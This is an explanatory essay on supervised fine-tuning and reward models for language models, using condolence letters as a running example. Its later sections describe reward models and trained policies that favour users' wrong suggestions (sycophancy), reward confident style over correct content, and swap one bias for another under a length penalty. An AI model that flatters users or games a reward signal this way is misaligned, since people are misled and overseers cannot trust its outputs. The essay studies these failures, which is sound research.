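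It is also unclear what recovery would mean for text. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, but a language model normally can't delete what it has written. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that learning to recover from mistakes is therefore not an obvious benefit of RL for language models, and they look for RL's value elsewhere. A letter that begins "I will always remember" can still continue truthfully with "the way you talked about his garden". Once the model has invented an afternoon among his roses, it can correct the letter only with an awkward retraction.

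Interaction can help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct an artificial task in which the expert's behaviour is very complicated but the score is simple. A learner that receives scores for its own choices learns the task after a few attempts, while one that copies the expert needs a huge number of demonstrations. Adding scores to the expert's recorded choices doesn't help, because the learner needs scores for choices the expert never made.

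### Style without ability

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained mainly on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

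The researchers were impressed at first, but targeted tests showed no improvement in factual accuracy, general knowledge or coding. On factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training did change the style of the answers. Before training, a LLaMA model used a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. With the most training data, this rose to 81%, about as often as ChatGPT matched itself on a second attempt. One imitation answer about a machine learning algorithm had ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but its content was completely wrong.

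This is a problem for learned rewards as well as for SFT. The crowd workers made the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models, and without expertise or much time, they missed the errors. A reward model trained on their judgments would probably learn to favour the same confident style.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, which raised the larger model's score from 20% to 27%. This fits a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that the most useful training facts were those the model got right only some of the time. Training on them gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it already got right consistently. Fine-tuning of this kind may work largely by making partly accessible knowledge easier to retrieve.

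### The case for a thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful about imitation in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and answers. Three quarters came from internet forums and how-to articles, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

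These results are based on crowd preferences too, so some of LIMA's success may be due to style. But the researchers also read 50 of its answers closely and judged half excellent and only six failures. Much of its success probably comes from the large pretrained model, since Gudibande and colleagues found that a bigger base model helped far more than extra imitation data.

LIMA also relied on more human judgement than the phrase "SFT alone" suggests. Its developers took the top answer to each question from the Stack Exchange forums and required a score of at least 10 from users' votes. In a separate test on a smaller model, filtering forum answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues also found that the likelihood the model assigned to held-out answers did not track the quality of what it wrote, so they chose by hand which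 saved version to keep. People thus judged quality before and after training, but the loss did not include those judgements.

Later work supports part of LIMA's claim that fine-tuning mainly teaches format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) finds that improvements in style and formatting level off after about 100 examples, but reasoning keeps improving with more examples. It also finds that models can learn and use facts from after their pretraining when fine-tuned. The gains in reasoning and knowledge count against a strong reading of LIMA and against the idea that imitation can teach only style.

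*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the shallow changes that alignment training makes from the deeper ones. The shallow changes alone made a base model's responses safe and non-toxic, but the model still did worse than the fully trained one on school mathematics and truthfulness. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar split in a one-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT taught the form of an answer and RL then improved the reasoning. The rewards came from checking outcomes, so the finding may not extend to open-ended writing such as letters of condolence.

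### Is the writer a ceiling?

Gudibande and colleagues remark that a model trained to imitate another can become, at most, roughly as capable as the model it copies. They didn't test this, and their imitation models never came close enough to ChatGPT's accuracy for the limit to matter.

For exact imitation, the claim is true on average. If the model's distribution of letters is close to the writer's, its average grade can't be much higher or lower than the writer's. But developers can train on only the best answers, as LIMA's did, so that the model imitates something better than the typical forum user. A model can also learn from specialists in many fields and gain a wider range than any of them. And it may have learned far more in pretraining than the writers of its demonstrations knew, so that a few examples of good form let it answer questions they couldn't.

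A model can also be right more often than its writers by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 writers give the right date for a battle and the other 40 give various wrong ones. A perfect imitator that samples from this distribution is right 60% of the time, but one that always gives the most probable date is always right. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that Llama, before they trained it, was right more often when they took the most common of several sampled answers. This works less well for open-ended tasks such as writing letters of condolence, because good letters rarely match word for word and the most probable letter is likely to be a stock one like C.

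So a model trained by imitation can sometimes write better than its references, but the training signal can't steer it towards doing so. Suppose the model occasionally writes a fifth letter to Ruth, E, that is better than anything its writers produced. Fine-tuning on A gives E no more credit than it gives the fabrication. Training with a scorer that rates E above the other letters could make E more likely, even if nobody involved could have written it.

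## Whether a fine-tuned model can judge its own answers

If the model does write a letter as good as E, developers still need a way to identify it. Fine-tuning already provides two candidate measures, and neither needs a human judgement. The validation loss is the average loss on reference answers that developers keep out of the training data, and they use it to check whether the model is still improving. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text, and developers can compute it for any response, including the model's own.

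### Validation loss

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After one epoch, or pass through the data, the models began to overfit, meaning that they fitted the training examples better but their validation loss got worse. Developers usually stop there, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs because further passes improved both the reward model's score and people's ratings. They then chose which saved version of the model to keep based on the reward model's score, not the validation loss.

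The condolence example shows how the loss can get worse while the letters get better. Suppose that B is the reference for a validation prompt and the model starts with its original probabilities, 0.30 each for A and B. Its loss is 1.20, as it was for A. After many epochs, it gives A 0.90, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.02. The loss on B is now −log 0.05, or 3.00, but the chance that the model writes one of the two good letters has risen from 60% to 95%. The log loss is high because the model gives little probability to a wording that somebody used. This doesn't matter to Ruth, who will receive only one letter. The model has lost diversity, which ratings of single responses don't detect.

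LIMA reports a similar mismatch and chose its model by hand. OpenAI used a reward model to choose the SFT model that it compared with InstructGPT, so that baseline had already benefited from a learned reward. OpenAI also used the reward model to pick the saved versions of two other fine-tuned baselines, and to decide which of two researchers had found the better text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts after each spent an hour searching. The InstructGPT paper's comparison between SFT and RL therefore probably understates what a learned reward adds to a process that has none.

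### Log-likelihood as a judge of summaries

A model's log-likelihoods can rank two letters, which its validation loss can't do because it describes the model as a whole. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether such rankings matched people's preferences, using pairs of summaries and the log-probabilities from their SFT models. They compared this method with their reward model, with picking the longer summary, and with ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same settings, so no method could succeed just by recognising the better model.

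The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method agreed with a labeller. Guessing would score 50%. The log-probabilities and rewards are from models with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summaries | Log-probability | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFT model, Reddit posts | 61.9% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
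| Large SFT model, Reddit posts | 54.3% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Large model trained on human feedback, Reddit posts | 47.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Large SFT model, news articles | 47.6% | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

Log-probability gave some information about the quality of the small model's summaries, where it agreed with labellers almost as often as a second labeller did. For the large SFT model's summaries of Reddit posts, it agreed with them less often than picking the longer summary did. In the last two rows, it agreed with labellers less than half the time. Using a bigger model didn't reliably improve agreement. Log-probabilities from a model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers in 58.7%, 54.5%, 48.0% and 45.7% of comparisons. The reward model roughly matched a second labeller in every row.

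Length explains part of the failure. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer texts tend to score lower however good they are. On the Reddit posts, the large model's log-probability was higher for the shorter summary about 70% to 74% of the time, while labellers tended to prefer the longer one. It also tended to be higher for summaries that copied more from the post. If the sender added a third sentence to Ruth's card, saying what her father grew, the card might improve, but its log-likelihood would almost certainly fall. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would reduce the bias towards short texts, but stock phrases would still score higher than a word like "garden".

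### The likelihood trap

Length is only part of the problem. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) kept length fixed. They gave GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters, the first 20 words of a text and had it write 30 more tokens. Crowd workers then rated 100 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods, on a five-point scale.

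The ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. A 30-token text scores −58 if each token has a probability of about 14%. One opening was a complaint that a company had changed its phone menu to push customers towards email. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a string of garbled names, one at −86 was a sensible further complaint, and one at −23 mostly repeated the opening. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern the likelihood trap.

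Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a likelihood above the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces such text, but a search for the most likely text would. Zhang and colleagues also built a sampler that favoured likely texts but discarded any above the turning point. It performed worse than the usual methods, which adjust probabilities one token at a time, so even below the turning point likelihood was only a rough guide to quality.

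GPT-2 is an old, small model that was not fine-tuned on demonstrations, so current models may repeat themselves much less. For short summaries, Stiennon and colleagues got better results by always taking the most probable next token than by sampling more freely. Likely text is probably safer when the source limits what a good response can say. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is often a reasonable reply in conversation, but that a chatbot that gives it every time is useless. Letter C has the same weakness, since it would suit almost any bereavement.

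### A reward from the model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that a model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, which developers can extract without further training. Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it.

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a writer can expect from adding token a to the text s, counting everything that follows. Assume that the writer usually chooses tokens with a high Q but sometimes chooses others, with probability

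p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α),

where the sum runs over every token b that could come next. The smaller α is, the more consistently the writer takes the best option. With α = 1, this is the softmax formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q that makes the writer's actual choices most likely, and SFT looks for the logits that do the same. The two problems have the same solutions, so Li and colleagues take the logits as Q.

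To find the reward for a single token, define the value of a text as V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α). The token's reward is Q(s, a) minus V(s′), the value of the text once the token is in place. Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives Q(s, a) = α log p(a | s) + V(s), so

r(s, a) = α log p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we add up the rewards for a whole response y to a prompt x, each token's V(s′) cancels the next token's V(s). The total is

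r(x, y) = α log p(y | x) + V(x).

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every letter to Ruth. Ranking letters by this reward is therefore the same as ranking them by log-likelihood, which Stiennon and colleagues had already found to be a weak measure of quality. The algebra shows only that the reward follows probability. It does not establish the conclusion of *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same proof, that pretraining creates a reward function for the logical consistency of the data.

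With α = 1 and the original probabilities, the formula gives A and B equal rewards and D a reward 0.69 lower, which is the right order. The single step of SFT on A described earlier raised A's logit by 0.70 and lowered B's by 0.30, so the rewards of these two equally good letters now differ by 1.00. Under the standard formula for turning rewards into preferences, that gap predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time. In this case, fine-tuning on a good demonstration made the reward less accurate.

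The proof is valid, but it relies on a disputed assumption about how writers choose what to write. Under that assumption, they write better things more often, so frequency measures quality. If 20 of 100 writers embellish their letters as D does and 10 send the stock letter, C, the method will rate D above C. The assumption is more plausible for carefully chosen experts than for the whole web. The proof's guarantee also weakens with length. The error in a predicted preference is at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. For a 50-token letter with α = 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 1.25, which rules nothing out because the error can never exceed 1.

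Even so, the method performed about as well as the best of four trained reward models when Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They tested it on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The method picked the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best trained model. Its advantage came from the chat questions, where it scored 84.7% and no trained model exceeded 71.2%. At least one trained model beat it on each of mathematics, code, safety and the hardest pairs.

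The tests behind these results differ from those of Stiennon and colleagues, which may explain why the findings appear to conflict. Two summaries sampled from one model may be closer in quality than the pairs in RM-Bench, and Qwen2.5 is much more capable than the models OpenAI used in 2020. Alibaba had also trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning after SFT, so its probabilities may already reflect judgements of quality. The RM-Bench test therefore doesn't show how good a reward would be if it came from imitation alone.

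Instructions in the prompt also changed the scores a great deal. On pairs that reflected academic preferences, the method chose correctly 76.9% of the time when the prompt described an academic setting and 30.4% when it described entertainment. This sensitivity to the prompt is an advantage over a reward model with one fixed standard. If the prompt stressed that the sender had never met Ruth's father, D should become less likely and its reward should fall.

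Rewards taken from a model's probabilities may still be a poor choice when developers have comparisons to train on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that these rewards generalise worse than rewards from a separate scoring layer, even when both learn from the same data. Its analysis suggests this is because training on one response changes the reward for another in a way that depends partly on the specific tokens in each, so what the model learns about A may not carry over to a paraphrase like B.

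Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL, using a fixed copy of the model to compute the rewards. The trained model's average score on five sets of maths problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In one example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a clear solution. A model's most probable answer to a maths problem is often right, so making that answer more probable can help.

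Open-ended writing is a less promising case. The reward is the log-likelihood plus a constant, so a policy that fully maximised it would always write the most probable response, and for GPT-2 the most probable text was the most repetitive. In the maths experiment, a small penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution (a KL penalty) discouraged this. Li and colleagues also show that a second round of the same training would add nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for its own reward. They warn that a model could reward itself for statements that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

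### Asking the model for a verdict

A developer can also show the model Ruth's message and letter D, ask whether the letter claims anything the sender couldn't know, and read off the probability of "Yes". This measures the likelihood of a verdict on the letter rather than the likelihood of the letter itself, which the previous method measured, so a fluent and probable letter can get a bad mark. Pretraining makes this possible, presumably because the web contains many reviews, corrections and arguments about quality.

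The model's stated verdict may be less accurate than its internal information would allow. When Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, with the probability of "Yes" as the score, it chose the better chat response only 60.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% using its log-likelihoods. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal states of general models such as Llama and Mistral can also recover signals of quality. However, these classifiers need their own training, so their success doesn't mean that the model would give the same judgement if asked.

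Verdicts are hardest to trust when there is no answer key and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on such a task by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

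People found this hard too. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some had misread a proposal, but they often disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against novelty. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

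The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 trials out of 20, so the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing and the others are not. Extra reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but Baig and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the other models they tested at several settings.

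Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues supplied examples of researchers' judgements, the models often inferred crude rules, such as that a particular researcher liked certain techniques.

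A LessWrong commenter objected that the test in *TASTE* gave neither side enough time to form a considered view. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. This is a fair objection to treating 60% as the limit of what models can do. The labels also come from only ten people, and a model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right.

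Research proposals are an extreme case, and most models would probably be much better at spotting the invented afternoon in D. But all the models in *TASTE* are far more capable than the ones in the early SFT experiments and have had much more training than SFT alone. A developer can't assume that a model that can write a plausible proposal can also tell whether that proposal is worth pursuing.

### Putting verdicts into training

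Ordinary SFT does not use whatever ability a model has to judge answers. During training, the model doesn't write its own letter and isn't asked to judge one, and the loss would not depend on its verdict anyway. Even if the model would correctly call D a fabrication when asked, SFT does not use that judgment to make it less likely to write D.

Self-rewarding training adds the missing step by having the model score several of its own answers to a prompt, then training it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Better judgement can then lead to better writing, but the model's errors in judgement also enter the reward. If it gives high scores for vivid detail without checking whether the sender could know it, D will get the top score and the model will learn to write more letters like it. This is a realistic worry because Lin and colleagues found that models are especially lenient when they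 judge writing.

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues train one model in a single phase as both a "player" that writes answers and a "referee" that judges them. They argue that the usual separate reward model limits how good the policy can become because it stays frozen while the policy improves. The referee learns from outside information as well as the model's own judgments, because the training data include response comparisons and reasoning problems with checkable answers, alongside open-ended instructions.

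SFT can also teach judging directly if the reference answers are judgements, as it did for Saunders and colleagues. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that generates its judgements as text, training it first on a large amount of unlabelled data and then with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a training prompt consists of Ruth's message, letters B and D, and a question about which letter is better, and the reference answer is "first". If the model gives "first" a probability of 0.6 and "second" 0.4, the usual SFT update raises the logit of "first" by 0.4 and lowers that of "second" by 0.4.

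The log loss suits this task much better than it suits letter writing. Only two replies are possible and one is right, so the update doesn't penalize a good paraphrase. It also teaches the model that B is better than D, which training on A could not do, whatever weight A was given. If the reference includes written reasons for the verdict, the loss again penalizes good paraphrases of the reasons, but the verdict is unaffected. Developers would need to show each pair in both orders, since a model might otherwise learn to prefer whichever letter came first.

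A model trained in this way won't necessarily write better letters, because it is trained to identify the better letter, not to write one. Its judgements affect its writing only if developers use them to select among its answers or to train it further. SFT on judgements overcomes the objection to SFT only by changing the data, because a person or another model must first have compared B with D.

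## How a reward model learns to score any response

People can compare only a tiny fraction of the letters that a model might write. A reward model extends their judgements to the rest.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers start with a prompt and several responses to it, usually from a model that has already been through SFT. A rater picks the better of two responses or ranks several. Ranking four letters to Ruth, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank responses this way for InstructGPT, using about 33,000 prompts, roughly two and a half times as many as for the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries, which came from the model in training, other models and the human-written references.

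When raters judge the model's own responses, they see the mistakes it makes. The model in the example writes D 15% of the time, so raters will sometimes see D and can mark it down.

Comparing responses is also easier for raters than writing demonstrations. According to Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, one of its open models, many of the developers first preferred demonstrations because these carry more information per example. They changed their minds because even skilled annotators wrote very differently from one another, and a model fine-tuned on their answers learned to imitate the poor ones too. The developers thought that annotators differed less when comparing two responses, and that they could choose sensibly between responses better than any they could have written themselves. This is the team's account of its experience, not a controlled experiment, but it fits Lambert's remark about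 poems and masterpieces.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how consistent such judgements were. Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The margins of error overlap, so the labellers probably did not agree with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other. The labellers needed detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback to reach that level. In an earlier project without this supervision, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

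A reward model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, so agreement of 73% may be high enough to train on, even though coin tosses would give 50%. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the same response in every pair. Two raters chosen at random then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random rater 80% of the time.

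However, comparisons also take a lot of work to collect. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against them. The team expected comparisons to have the greatest advantage over demonstrations on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

### Fitting a single number

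A language model turns its input text into a long list of numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a logit for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues began with their SFT model and gave the new layer random starting values, so its scores were meaningless at first. Training then adjusts the model so that its scores predict the raters' choices.

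The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l is

p = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The subscripts stand for the winner and the loser. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

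loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose that after training, the scores for the letters to Ruth are 1 for A, 1 for B, 0.4 for C and −1 for D.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Predicted chance that the first letter wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 0.50 |
| A against C | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C against D | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| A against D | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Each comparison pushes the winner's score up by 1 − p and the loser's down by the same amount, where p is the probability the model gave to that result. Before training, when all the scores are about equal, a verdict for A over D pushes A up by 0.5 and D down by 0.5. Once A leads by 2 points, the model gives A a 0.88 chance of winning, so another verdict for A pushes each score by only 0.12. A verdict for D would push each by 0.88 in the other direction. If 88 of 100 raters choose A and 12 choose D, the pushes cancel (88 × 0.12 = 12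 × 0.88) and the gap stays at 2.

If raters split evenly between the reference (A) and the good paraphrase (B), the same arithmetic keeps their scores equal, because the pushes cancel when the scores match. Comparisons can also put B's score well above D's, which SFT on A could not do.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. Adding 5 to all four scores changes none of the probabilities in the table, and neither does adding a different amount for each prompt. A limerick written for another user isn't better than letter A just because it scores 3. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, which makes the numbers easier to read but does not put different prompts on a common scale. A high score also doesn't show that a response is good, since one of four terrible letters would still rank first.

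Doubling all the scores keeps the responses in the same order but raises the predicted chance that A beats D from 0.88 to 0.98. We can therefore use the size of the gap between two scores to predict how lopsided the raters' choices will be.

### Scoring a letter that nobody has rated

The reward model takes any text as input and returns a score. If the language model later writes letter E, which is better than any of its demonstrations, the reward model can score it immediately. The accuracy of that score depends on how well the reward model generalises from the letters that raters saw.

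This requires the network to represent what influenced the raters' choices. To mark down new letters like D, it must connect "I never met him" in the prompt with a claim to remember him in the response. Pretraining probably teaches much of this ability, which is one reason to build a reward model from a language model. The comparisons must also separate what raters cared about from whatever happened to accompany it. If the honest letter was also the longer one in every pair, honesty and length explain the choices equally well, and the model may learn to reward either. A single pair in which raters chose a short honest letter over a long dishonest one would be evidence against rewarding length, much as Goldberg's "no" from the teacher is evidence against a wrong rule.

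Developers check generalisation by holding back some comparisons and measuring how many the reward model predicts correctly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. They also had labellers make minimal edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Those edits would barely change a measure based on shared words, so the reward model must have learned something about content.

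### How well current reward models do

Public benchmarks let people compare reward models from different developers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. Its "Ties" questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. The scores for Ruth's letters would pass this test if A, B and C all counted as acceptable, because those three span 0.6 points and the lowest is 1.4 above D.

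The top model in their results, with 84.1% overall and 81.2% on Ties, came from the Chinese company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained it and seven other models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. People labelled a core set of comparisons using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more, using the human labels on similar pairs as examples, and an automatic filter extended the collection to 26 million pairs. The smallest of the eight models, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2% for the company's earlier model, which was 45 times larger. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the loss function had not consistently improved variants of that earlier model.

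The table compares the earlier model with one of the new ones. The figures for RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style, come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | 27B model, 2024 | 8B model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning pairs | 50% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the right response out of four | about 25% | 75.3% | 78.2% |
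| RM-Bench, hard pairs | Content against style | 50% | 42.1% | 70.1% |
| PPE Preference | Choices by real users | 50% | 63.6% | 70.6% |

The older model has a near-perfect score on the original RewardBench but scored below chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs, so style must often have outweighed content in its scores. Another of the new 8-billion-parameter models, built on Llama 3.1, reached 86.5% on those pairs.

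Most of these tests measure little of what makes a condolence letter good. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that, of its benchmarks, only PPE Preference reflects open-ended preferences, while the others rely mainly on criteria that can be checked against a right answer. False statements and broken instructions are usually easier to identify than dull prose.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested the harder judgement with 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese. The researchers removed responses with factual or serious grammatical errors, avoided large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on the better piece. Four reward models of the kind described here picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. None belonged to the newer Skywork series. The published English results for two unrelated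 models are also almost identical in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but dropping one of the two raises the average only to 53.5%.

Three models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict did better, averaging about 65%, and the best reached 81.8% in English. But the written reasons may not explain the verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such reasons with critiques written by people and found that even leading models gave flawed reasons for 20% to 30% of their correct verdicts. In one example, about messages to a friend who had lost his job, the model criticised one message because "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre, while the human critic objected that the other message brushed the friend's feelings aside.

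A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted success well when developers used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, but that reinforcement learning results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences that vary from user to user, reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between how it ranks reward models and the quality of the policies trained with them.

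### A taste for length

A reward model learns what raters choose, including choices they make for poor reasons. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model had learned the raters' preference for longer summaries and applied it more strongly than they did.

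Developers have since tried to correct reward models' bias toward longer responses, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long as the concise one. A model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so more often when it was concise, and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a padded correct one.

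One remedy, ODIN, trains separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Other methods subtract an estimate of what length contributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two earlier fixes often helped on pairs where length was misleading but hurt on pairs where the longer response was better. Combining several reward models helps somewhat, but *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that their errors often coincide.

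Fein and colleagues instead changed the network's internal numbers. They averaged these over long correct answers and over short correct answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes length, and removed that component before the scoring layer. When the reward models then chose among 64 responses to each prompt in a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

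Removing one bias can also expose another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a Skywork reward with a penalty for length. Its responses became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the penalty. They reviewed 30 published works on such remedies and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained on it will write new ones.

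### A taste for agreement

Reward models can also favour responses that agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five models then favoured that suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. They also tended to penalise answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

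*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the comparisons themselves and found mixed evidence for the usual explanation that raters like flattery and the reward model learns this from them. In HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons by crowd workers, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. Votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena also often favoured validation, but in a third collection, Community Alignment, validation often counted against a response. In the first two, the preferred responses were only slightly more likely to agree when they shouldn't have.

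Even with careful raters, a reward model could learn to favour agreement. If most users' claims are true, raters will usually be right to prefer the response that confirms them. The training data then fit both "agree with users" and "agree with users who are right", which differ only on pairs where the user is wrong. This may be why the method that worked for length failed for agreement. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

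### Raters who disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it reflects different standards. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. In 45.6% of pairs, each response had at least one person who preferred it. People agreed much more about harmlessness, with complete agreement on 87% of examples.

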